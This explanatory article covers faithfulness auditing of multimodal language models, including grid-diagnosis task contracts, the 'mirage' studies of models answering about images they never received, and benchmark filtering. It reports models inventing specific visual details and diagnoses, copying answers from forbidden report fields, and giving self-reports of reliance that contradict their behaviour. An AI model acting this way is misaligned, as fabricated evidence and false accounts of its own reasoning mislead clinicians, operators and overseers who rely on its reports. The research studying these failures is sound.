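# Faithfulness auditing of multimodal language models: testing whether a model uses the evidence its task requires

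## What the audit asks and the terms it needs

A multimodal language model accepts text and other kinds of input, such as images, audio, video or sensor readings, and answers in text. Each kind of input is called a modality. A faithfulness audit tests whether the model's answers depend on the inputs that the task requires, and whether the model's account of what it used matches its behaviour. The auditor works from outside the model, removing or replacing one input, keeping everything else the same, and recording any change in the answer.

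Zhao, Yue and Wang (2026), in *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis*, built such an audit for electricity networks. Suppose a line has failed and a control room asks a model what kind of event occurred, giving it a map of the network, a set of measurements and a written incident report. An engineer would answer from the map and the measurements, because they record which lines are in service and how the system behaved. But the report already names the event, and the model gets the right answer by copying that name.

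Accuracy, the share of answers that match the answer key, cannot reveal the copying because the key contains only the name of the event. When the reports in the test set are right, a model that copies the name from the report earns the same score as one that works it out from the measurements. Their scores can differ when a report is wrong or missing, which is when a control room would most want an independent reading.

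Operators have practical reasons to care whether a model uses the evidence. The California grid operator has piloted a language-model assistant for checking maintenance requests, and Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, stress that human staff make the final decision. Those staff have to judge how far to trust a suggestion, and the assistant's past accuracy is of little help if the suggestion merely repeats the paperwork. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes one expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why.

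Accuracy alone does not show whether a model used the evidence its task requires. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 questions about 93 pictures, each separated into layers that hold the background and the individual objects. Annotators marked the layers needed to answer each question. When eleven open-weight models saw the whole picture together with all its layers, they answered 58.7% of the questions correctly, but gave both the right answer and the right set of supporting layers only 9.0% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model tested, scored 88.3% and 47.4% on the same measures. The joint scores are strict, because one extra layer counts as a failure, and they rely on the model's own report of which layers it used. Another result does not rely on that report. In some conditions the layers arrived one after another, so an answer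 given before the marked layers appeared could not have been based on them. Counting only the correct answers given after those layers appeared lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 27.0%.

### How a multimodal model takes in an image

A language model works on sequences of vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. To handle images or audio, it needs vectors of the same length that represent them. In the usual design, as described in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026), developers use a small connector to join an encoder already trained on images or audio to a language model trained separately on text, then train the combination further.

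*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and the encoder produces a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16. The connector, here a single matrix multiplication, then converts the remaining 256 vectors to the language model's input width, and they go into the prompt with the words of the question.

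From that point the language model treats the whole prompt as one sequence. Its layers use attention, which lets each position draw information from other positions in proportions that the model computes. *LatentLens* (2026) explains that text positions can attend to the information at image positions. The design does not require them to do so to any great extent. The language model can also use what it learned from text, which is often enough to produce a fluent answer, and sometimes a correct one, without an image. The components also differ greatly in size. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a vision encoder with 550 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a language model with about 31 billion, and a maximum of between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image, depending on the setting. This difference in size does not establish whether a model uses its images.

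Some recent models have no encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 passes patches of raw pixels through one matrix multiplication, and treats sound the same way in chunks of 40 milliseconds. Such a model could mix sound, image and text from its first layer. To test whether it does, Harwath and colleagues held a speech recording fixed while changing the text and picture that came with it. The internal representation of the speech barely changed through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, with a similarity well above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means no change. On questions that need both picture and sound, the model was also as accurate when the early layers processed each modality separately as when they processed them together. The early layers had in effect become encoders, so the two designs differ less for an auditor than they appear to. In both, each modality enters at its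 own positions in the sequence, and the auditor can remove it without changing the rest.

The grid study used a simpler setup, in which Zhao and colleagues gave three small, compressed models the map, the measurements and the report as serialised records, meaning data written out in sequence. The experiment therefore tests which source of information a model uses, and is weaker evidence about whether a model can read a drawn map.

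### Three quantities and three comparisons

The audit compares required evidence, self-reported reliance and behavioural reliance. Required evidence is the set of inputs a correct answer should depend on, which the auditor specifies before testing the model. Self-reported reliance is the model's description of the inputs it used to reach its answer. Behavioural reliance is how much the answer changes when the auditor removes or replaces each input in turn.

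To make the three comparable, Zhao and colleagues express each as a set of weights that sum to one across the modalities. In the grid example, the required weights might be 0.5 for the map, 0.5 for the measurements and 0 for the report. Suppose the model claims weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The auditor then removes the inputs one at a time and finds that the answer depends almost wholly on the report, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

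The study measures agreement by cosine similarity. For two sets of weights *u* and *v* this is the sum of the products *uᵢvᵢ*, divided by the lengths of the two vectors, and for weights of this kind it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same proportions). Three pairings are possible:

- Self-report against required evidence, which the study calls claimed alignment, comes to 0.98.
- Behaviour against required evidence, or grounding, comes to 0.08.
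- Self-report against behaviour, or explanation fidelity, comes to 0.22.

An engineer who saw only the model's statement would find it nearly perfect. If the same model had reported weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.9, explanation fidelity would rise to 1, but grounding would stay at 0.08 because describing the behaviour accurately does not improve it. None of the three scores depends on whether the answer was right, so the study scores task performance separately. In the grid models, claimed alignment exceeded grounding by an average of 0.024 under stressed conditions, a far smaller gap than in this invented case.

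### Faithfulness and plausibility

The word "faithfulness" comes from research on explaining the output of language systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". It can be one without the other, and they argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to suspect it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in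 AI explanations as an ethical issue.

Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules apply directly to the audit. First, people should not judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who could do so would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Second, an evaluation should not rely on reference answers supplied by people, because these reflect beliefs about what the model *should* do. Required evidence is such a reference, so claimed alignment, however high, is not evidence of faithfulness. It shows only that the self-report lists the inputs an engineer would like it to list. Testing whether the self-report is true of the model requires comparing it with the model's behaviour.

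A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers. They also ask for faithfulness to be measured in degrees rather than judged as yes or no. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the two will always differ on some input, and every method would fail a strict test.

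Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models, and it regards validating faithfulness as an open problem. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) respond by defining *behavioural* faithfulness as agreement between what a model states about its dependence on an input and what it does when they remove or restore that input. They make no claim about internal computation. Explanation fidelity is faithfulness in this narrower sense.

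"Grounding" has an older meaning in visual question answering, where it refers to reliance on the relevant parts of the image. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) proposed a single measure that requires a model both to identify the relevant objects and to rely on them. The grid audit works with whole inputs, so it is less precise about which parts a model relies on, but it keeps its comparisons separate, which shows where they disagree.

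### Four properties that are easily confused

A model may answer correctly, base its answers on the required evidence, report honestly what it used, or be robust to missing input, meaning that it performs about as well when an input is absent. Any of these can hold while the other three fail. The example here uses four invented models and 100 grid incidents of five equally common types, so guessing gets about 20 right. The last score is measured with one input missing, the one whose absence lowers the score most.

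| Model | What its answers depend on | What it says they depend on | Right with all inputs | Right with one input missing | The one property it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The event named in the report | Map and measurements | 95 | 20 | Correct answers |
| B | Map and measurements, often misread | The report | 40 | 20 | Grounding |
| C | The first event the report mentions, often only a suspicion | The report | 40 | 20 | An honest account |
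| D | Nothing: it always names the same event | All three inputs equally | 20 | 20 | Robustness |

Model B's failure is a familiar one. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) describes a picture in which a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. A model asked about the colour of the boy's umbrella may read the red umbrella accurately but treat that reading as evidence that the boy's is red. The wrong answer still comes from the image, so removing the image could well change it. Removing an input can therefore show that the input affects the answer, but not that the model used it correctly.

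Model D needs a closer look because robustness is often treated as good in itself. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images together, then tested them without the image. Across 27 combinations of model design and dataset, the models lost an average of 4.74 points of F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The losses ranged from 0.08 to 20.29 points, and designs that mix the two inputs more heavily generally lost more. In 26 of the 27 settings, the model trained on both inputs also did worse on text alone than a model trained only on text. So part of the loss reflects a dependence learned in training, in addition to the missing information from the image.

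A small loss can be a good or bad sign, depending on which input carried the evidence. If text and image carry the same evidence, a model can use both properly and still do well with only one. If only the image carries it, a model that uses the image must do worse without it, so a steady score is a reason to suspect that the model never used the image. Teja and colleagues point out, about their layered pictures, that a model that answers without the required evidence will look robust when that evidence is delayed or degraded.

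Robustness also does not establish whether a model's account is honest. Javadov and colleagues separate how well a model performs with an input missing from whether it recognises what the missing input would have changed. They ask the model whether its current inputs suffice, then restore the missing one. If the model said its inputs sufficed and its answer now changes, they record a "silent sufficiency failure", whether or not the original answer was correct.

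## How models answer correctly without the image

The problem is older than the current models. In visual question answering, a system receives a picture and a written question about it, and the wording of the question often gives away the likely answer. If most of the pictures paired with "What sport is this?" show tennis, a system can score well by always answering "tennis". Researchers call this kind of regularity a language prior. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal and colleagues (2017) tried to weaken it by pairing each question with two similar pictures that call for different answers, so no single answer could be right for both. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) cites that study among those showing that models often rely on language priors instead of visual evidence. Benchmark designers have since added filters. MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 30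 academic subjects, leaves out questions that text-only models could solve, yet recent models still answer 45% to 50% of its questions correctly without the images.

### Questions about images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model answers a question about an image it never received. They call the answer a mirage if it describes visual content and shows no sign of doubt. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which the task is valid but the model adds false details, such as an object that isn't in the image it received. A mirage can lead to a correct answer, which makes it harder to notice.

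Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and retinal photographs to number plates, floor plans and satellite views. The researchers sent each question as plain text through the developers' APIs, with no further instructions and no hint that an image was missing. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

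The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some were also tested with reasoning reduced or switched off. All had average mirage rates above 60%. Course notes from the University of Virginia give 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the microscopic features typical of that tissue.

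These rates depend heavily on the prompt, and also on the interface. When the prompt included a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. In the developers' own chat applications, the models noticed the missing image more often, but they produced mirages again when a line was added saying that the message had one attachment.

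The automated judge is a smaller worry. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used the same judging instructions with a different judge model and compared its verdicts with human labels. The verdicts agreed well with the labels when the image was blank, but the judge counted too many mirages when the model received a wrong image, a condition Phantom-0 does not include.

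Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a final diagnosis from a missing medical image, 200 times in each of five fields. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but the model named a disease more often than it gave either of these. Heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma were frequent answers. The prompt stated that an image was attached and demanded a diagnosis, so the results show how the model answers under that pressure. They don't measure how often a failed upload in a hospital would cause a false alarm.

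Nobody appears to have published Phantom-0 results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The nearest evidence comes from Miah and colleagues, who tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. They showed each question with its own image, with two kinds of unrelated image and with a black image, so three quarters of the cases had an invalid image. The models answered on an invalid image in 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases, where 75.0% is the highest possible figure. Even the model with the lowest rate answered about 76% of the questions it should have declined.

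Ahmed and colleagues used a more lenient rule, which does not count an accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage. Under that rule, the mirage rate for Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fell with size, from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. However, Asadi and colleagues found that a newer version of a model can have a higher mirage rate than an older one.

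### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues next ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, once with the images and once without, keeping the prompts the same. The second run is a text-only control, in which the model receives only the question. Three benchmarks cover general subjects (MMMU-Pro and two sets of questions about videos, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). The other three cover radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and specialist medical knowledge (MedXpertQA-MM).

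The mirage score is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. The models averaged 70% to 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

The mirage score does not correct for chance. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 50% accuracy without the image and 70% with it. Its mirage score is 50/70, or 71%, even though random guessing would also average 50%. This matters for VQA-RAD because the version in this study consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. Subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies before dividing would correct this and reduce the score in the example to zero.

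Exact counts of correct image-free answers are available for three models on three of the benchmarks. The table gives these models' mirage scores before and after the correction. Chance is 20% for the two benchmarks with five options and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four.

| Benchmark | Model | Correct without images (%) | Correct with images (%) | Mirage score (%) | Score after subtracting chance (%) |
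|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
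| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

Even after the correction, the models achieve between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance performance from text alone. Gemini 3 Pro scores highest of the three with images and lowest without them on all three benchmarks, so text explains the smallest share of the highest scores. The counts also conflict with one of the study's headline claims, that for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM, and both gains exceed its accuracy without images. Separate runs might explain the conflict.

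Open-ended questions are a clearer test because models cannot guess from a list of options. Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from 4,751 questions in ten benchmarks and gave the questions to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout. For 46.1% of all the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the share was only 17.5% for open-ended questions that did not call for a yes or no. The result is weak evidence about GPT-5.5, which returned nothing in 79% of the image-free cases under a tight output limit.

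The image helped much more in some subjects than in others, raising average accuracy by 77 points on scanned documents but by 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM. Models also declined most often where they needed the image most. On average, they acknowledged that it was missing in 43% of the document questions and almost never in MicroVQA. The three models in the table, which had room for extended reasoning, gained between 17 and 40 points on MedXpertQA-MM, so the small average gain is not a fixed property of that benchmark.

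### A text-only model and the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters and no visual input. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays, and removed every image. On the benchmark's held-out test questions, the model beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

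Memorised test questions are an unlikely cause, because the base model came out about nine months before the benchmark. Shortcuts are more likely. These are cues that predict the answer but are not evidence the task allows. They can come from how often a finding occurs, how the wrong options are worded, or patterns left by the language model that helped write the questions.

The comparison with radiologists is uneven because the text-only model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, while the radiologists presumably had no practice with the benchmark's phrasing. The model's higher score suggests that the questions contain shortcuts. It doesn't show that a model can diagnose from text better than a doctor can from an X-ray, or that general-purpose models use the same shortcuts. General-purpose models do find some shortcuts without special training, though. The five that Ahmed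 and colleagues tested averaged 61% on ReXVQA without images and 74% with them, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers have often looked for questions that can be answered from the text alone by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare this "guess mode" with "mirage mode", in which they omitted the image without telling the model. The prompts were the same except that guess mode added a statement that the image had been removed and a request for a best guess with a reason.

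Accuracy was lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks tested. Among the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23, guess mode did better in 5, and the two tied in 2. If the prompts were equally good and the subjects independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand trials.

The researchers infer that models operate in two modes. In guess mode, the model reasons cautiously from the obvious content of the question. In mirage mode, it proceeds as if the image were there, and so draws on associations and hidden patterns that it doesn't use in guess mode. Familiarity with the benchmark also seems to help, since naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

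The accuracy difference is better supported than this explanation. The comparison used one model and one wording of the request, which also asked for a reason, and any of these could affect the score. Whatever the explanation, a filter that relies on guess mode will miss questions that the same model can answer from text when the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing.

### Removing the questions that text can answer

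B-Clean, the filter that Asadi and colleagues propose, removes the images without telling the models. Every model in the comparison first answers the whole benchmark this way. The filter then discards every question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions to discard, but the researchers did not use it for the published scores.

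The filter discarded about three quarters of each benchmark. The table gives accuracy with images on the full set and then on what remained.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

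Luck alone would account for many of the discarded questions. A model that guesses among five options is wrong with probability 0.8. Three models guessing independently are all wrong with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the filter would discard about 49% of the questions even if the text contained no clues. With four options, it would discard 58%. The observed 74% to 77% is well above that, but it is not an estimate of how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

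Adding models makes this worse, as Ahmed and colleagues found when they applied the rule to five models. It flagged 61.0% of multiple-choice questions, compared with the 69.9% that independent guessing would have flagged. For yes-or-no questions, the figures were 86.2% and 96.9%. The observed rates can be lower than the guessing rates because models sometimes decline to answer or return nothing, and because they tend to choose the same wrong option.

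The filtering also distorts scores on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter kept only questions that every model answered incorrectly without the image. If a model given the image repeats its earlier answer on half of these questions and guesses at random on the other half, it would get none of the first half right and a fifth of the second, for a score of 10%. A model can therefore score below chance by often repeating its image-free answers, even if the image does not mislead it.

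Faulty questions may also become more concentrated. If 3% of MicroVQA's answer keys were wrong, about 31 questions would have a wrong key. Models would rarely match those keys from text, so most of the 31 would survive, and they could make up as much as 13% of the 240 that remain. (The 3% is invented for illustration.)

High scores after filtering are more informative, and they suggest that models do use the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 68.2% of the 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly with the image, after getting all of them wrong without it. Guessing again at random would have got only about 25% right. The images must have contributed a great deal to those answers, in contrast to the collapse on MicroVQA.

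Asadi and colleagues also report that filtering changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three, but second and third place swapped on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. After filtering, those places were separated by 1.1 points on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 on MedXpertQA-MM, or about five and ten questions. Sampling error on such differences is around 3 points, so the new order may not hold. The researchers treat the filtered scores as valid only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

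They also acknowledge a more basic limit and do not claim that models never use images. A correct answer without the image shows that the text was enough, but not what the model does when it has both. For example, the wording of a question might suggest pneumonia, but a model given the X-ray might still answer "pneumonia" because of what the X-ray shows. Finding out which one the model relied on requires a case where text and image point to different answers, such as a question paired with a swapped image. Image-free accuracy therefore identifies questions on which an ordinary score cannot reveal behavioural reliance on the image, but it does not measure that reliance.

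### Why training permits it

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to what training rewards. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. Training adjusts a model to lower its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

Suppose that, for given inputs, the correct answers follow a distribution *p* and the model predicts a distribution *r*. The average loss is then H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*r*). The first term, the entropy, measures how uncertain the answer remains for anyone who has those inputs. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty for predicting the wrong distribution, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. The best model with access to the image therefore reaches a loss of H(*A*|*Q*,*V*), the uncertainty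 left by question and image together. A model whose answers never vary with the image can do no better than H(*A*|*Q*), the uncertainty left by the question alone. Their first proposition gives the difference:

H(*A*|*Q*) − H(*A*|*Q*,*V*) = I(*A*;*V*|*Q*)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. This is all the information about the answer that a model loses by ignoring the image.

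Suppose the text of a yes-or-no question predicts the answer with probability 0.9, and the image determines it. A model that uses the image can reach a loss of zero. If it ignores the image, its lowest possible average loss is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. That minimum would be a full bit if the text gave no clue to the answer, but only 0.08 bits if the text predicted the answer with probability 0.99.

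When ignoring the image raises the loss only slightly, a model that does so is close to the lowest possible loss, and the loss value alone can hardly distinguish it from one that uses the image. More data of the same kind would not change that. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition does not prove that training produces such a model. Using the image still lowers the loss whenever the image carries any information, and 0.469 bits is a considerable reduction. Their explanation of why training might nevertheless favour text is a hypothesis: the language model is already trained and can reduce most of the loss at once, which may leave the visual part with little to learn from.

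### Mirages as imputed images

The cost argument explains how a model could neglect an image it has, but not why it would describe one it lacks. Ahmed and colleagues address this in a second proposition. Ordinary training examples always include an image that fits the question, so the loss never measures how the model responds to a missing or unrelated image. Two models that agree on all the ordinary examples have the same loss, even if one declines to answer when the image is missing and the other invents a diagnosis.

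A model must still produce an answer when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it acts as if it averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question, weighting its answer for each by how likely that image is. In statistics, filling in a missing value from what is known is called imputation. For example, given a question about a mole, a photograph of melanoma might be 60% likely and one of a harmless mole 40% likely. If the model would classify either photograph correctly, averaging would lead it to answer "melanoma" 60% of the time without seeing one. If it instead relied on only the most likely image, it would answer "melanoma" every time.

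This would explain why Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses lean towards disease. People tend to collect and publish medical images because they show something noteworthy, so the likeliest image for a medical question is often abnormal. But only the first half of the proposition, that training leaves these responses unconstrained, has been proved. The averaging is an assumption, and the same diagnoses could arise from associations between words, without anything resembling an image inside the model. *Mirage Probes* (2026) allows for both explanations and looks for traces of mirages in models' internal representations.

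One experiment supports the idea that ordinary training doesn't teach models to refuse when an image is blank or unrelated to the question. Ahmed and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL further, using only questions with their correct images, and its mirage rate on blank and unrelated images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Their training method, TIDE, therefore adds such images with a refusal as the correct response. Short training answers may also have contributed to the rise. Most were only a few words long, and just instructing the original model to answer directly had raised its rate to 89.9%.

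## Deciding which evidence a task requires

A task can require an image even when a model can answer correctly without it. One question in SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark about images, asks for the colour of the sidewalk in a picture and offers blue, green, grey and brown. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, found that people could pick "grey" without the picture, because sidewalks are usually grey. The task still requires the picture, because the question is about one particular sidewalk and only the picture shows its colour.

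Evidence can lead to a correct answer without being required by the task. Evidence is merely sufficient if a model can use it to reach the right answer by some route, including a good guess. Helpful evidence makes the answer easier to reach, but a model can do the task without it. Forbidden evidence gives the answer away, so using it defeats the purpose of the task.

These categories can overlap. In the grid example, the event name in the incident report is both sufficient and forbidden, while the map and the measurements are required. Which evidence is required also depends on the task's purpose. If the purpose were only to file each report under the right heading, copying the event name would be appropriate.

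### The task contract

Zhao and colleagues write the requirement down in a task contract, which they complete before sending the model any test query. Each task has its own:

*T* = (*q*, *o*, *h*, *Y*, *p*, *d*, *E*, *L*, *g*)

Here *q* is the query and *Y* is the set of possible answers. The procedure *o* extracts the answer from the model's output, and *h* extracts the self-reported reliance. The function *p* scores the answer, and *d* measures how far two answers differ. The remaining entries record the judgement about evidence. *E* is the admissible evidence, *L* is the list of outcome-bearing fields, and *g* is the set of reference weights for the required evidence.

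An outcome-bearing field is a part of the input that contains the result the model is supposed to work out, such as the event name in the report. The model must not use it in place of the engineering evidence. Because the list consists of fields rather than whole inputs, an auditor could forbid the event name but allow the time of the first alarm from the same report.

Zhao and colleagues use three kinds of rules to set the weights. Structural rules give weight to the source that defines the answer. For a question about which lines are in service, that would be the network map. Generative rules apply to simulated events, where the experimenters know which signals the simulation altered. Conditional rules let the weights vary with facts registered in advance, such as the stage of the event. For example, early in a disturbance, the measurements might deserve more weight than a map that nobody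 has updated.

They then freeze the weights and the pass thresholds. Otherwise, an auditor who found a model relying on the report could decide afterwards that reports are acceptable evidence, which would raise the grounding score without any change to the model. Freezing prevents this, but it does not correct badly chosen weights.

Some scenarios lack one of the sources, so the contract includes a formula for adjusting the weights:

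*g* = (*a* ⊙ *w*) / **1**ᵀ(*a* ⊙ *w*)

The vector *w* holds the weights for a complete scenario, and *a* has a 1 for each available source and a 0 for each missing one. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and **1**ᵀ adds up the entries of the result. If the weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the second source is missing, *a* is (1, 0, 1). The products are 0.6, 0 and 0.1, which sum to 0.7, and dividing each by 0.7 gives (0.857, 0, 0.143). The missing source's weight is redistributed in proportion to the remaining weights, so the first source still has six times the weight of the third.

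The formula is undefined when every source with a positive weight is missing. For example, if the map and the measurements have weights of 0.5 each and only the report is available, the formula divides zero by zero. This failure is easy to notice. When only some of the weighted sources are missing, the formula still produces weights, but they make sense only if the remaining sources can provide the evidence that was lost.

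### Redundant, unique and synergistic evidence

Evidence is redundant if several inputs carry it alike, unique if only one input carries it, and synergistic if it emerges only when the inputs are combined. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, measure the three in bits. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two inputs and *Y* the answer. The mutual information I(*X*₁;*Y*) is the amount by which knowing *X*₁ reduces uncertainty about *Y*. With *R* for redundancy, *U*₁ and *U*₂ for the unique information in each input, and *S* for synergy:

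- I(*X*₁;*Y*) = *R* + *U*₁
- I(*X*₂;*Y*) = *R* + *U*₂
- I(*X*₁,*X*₂;*Y*) = *R* + *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *S*

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so the method needs one more definition. Liang and colleagues adopt an existing one, in which *U*₁ is the smallest possible value of I(*X*₁;*Y*|*X*₂), the information *X*₁ adds about the answer once *X*₂ is known. The minimum is over all joint distributions of the two inputs and the answer that preserve each input's own relationship with the answer.

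Two printouts of the same meter reading are redundant evidence, since either is enough. If only one of two printouts shows the reading, the evidence is unique to that one. Synergy is information that is available only from combining sources. For example, a hallway light may have a switch at each end and be on when exactly one switch is up. If both switches are set at random, seeing one leaves the chance that the light is on at 50%, but seeing both shows whether it is on. The full bit of information about the light is therefore synergy.

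Many cases are mixed. Suppose instead that a lamp is on only when both switches are up. The initial uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Seeing one switch reduces it to an average of 0.5 bits, because a switch that is down shows that the lamp is off, so each switch alone provides 0.31 bits. In the decomposition, those 0.31 bits are redundant, the other 0.5 are synergistic, and neither switch provides unique information.

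The amounts of unique and redundant information also depend on how the data are divided into inputs. Liang and colleagues found redundancy in simulated points described by *x* and *y* coordinates, but none when they described the same points by angle and distance. Similarly, an auditor who moves a column from a measurements file to a map file could change which evidence counts as unique, even though the task is the same.

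Reference weights do not capture these distinctions. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would suit both the duplicate printouts and the hallway switches, even though a model needs only one of the printouts but must see both switches to answer the question.

### When an indispensable source is missing

Renormalising the weights is reasonable if the remaining sources still determine the answer. If the answer depends on unique or synergistic evidence from the missing source, the model should decline to answer. The formula would still return (0.857, 0, 0.143), so a model that guessed from the two remaining sources in those proportions would get a perfect grounding score. A source's original weight does not indicate whether the model can answer without it, because a source with a weight of 0.3 may be just as indispensable as one with 0.6.

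Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, treat a question as unanswerable when the evidence does not unambiguously support one answer, including when several answers are equally defensible. They sort exam questions into four levels of dependence on the image: decorative, partial, essential and exclusive. They create unanswerable questions by masking, cropping or obscuring images at the essential and exclusive levels, and by altering the text at the other two.

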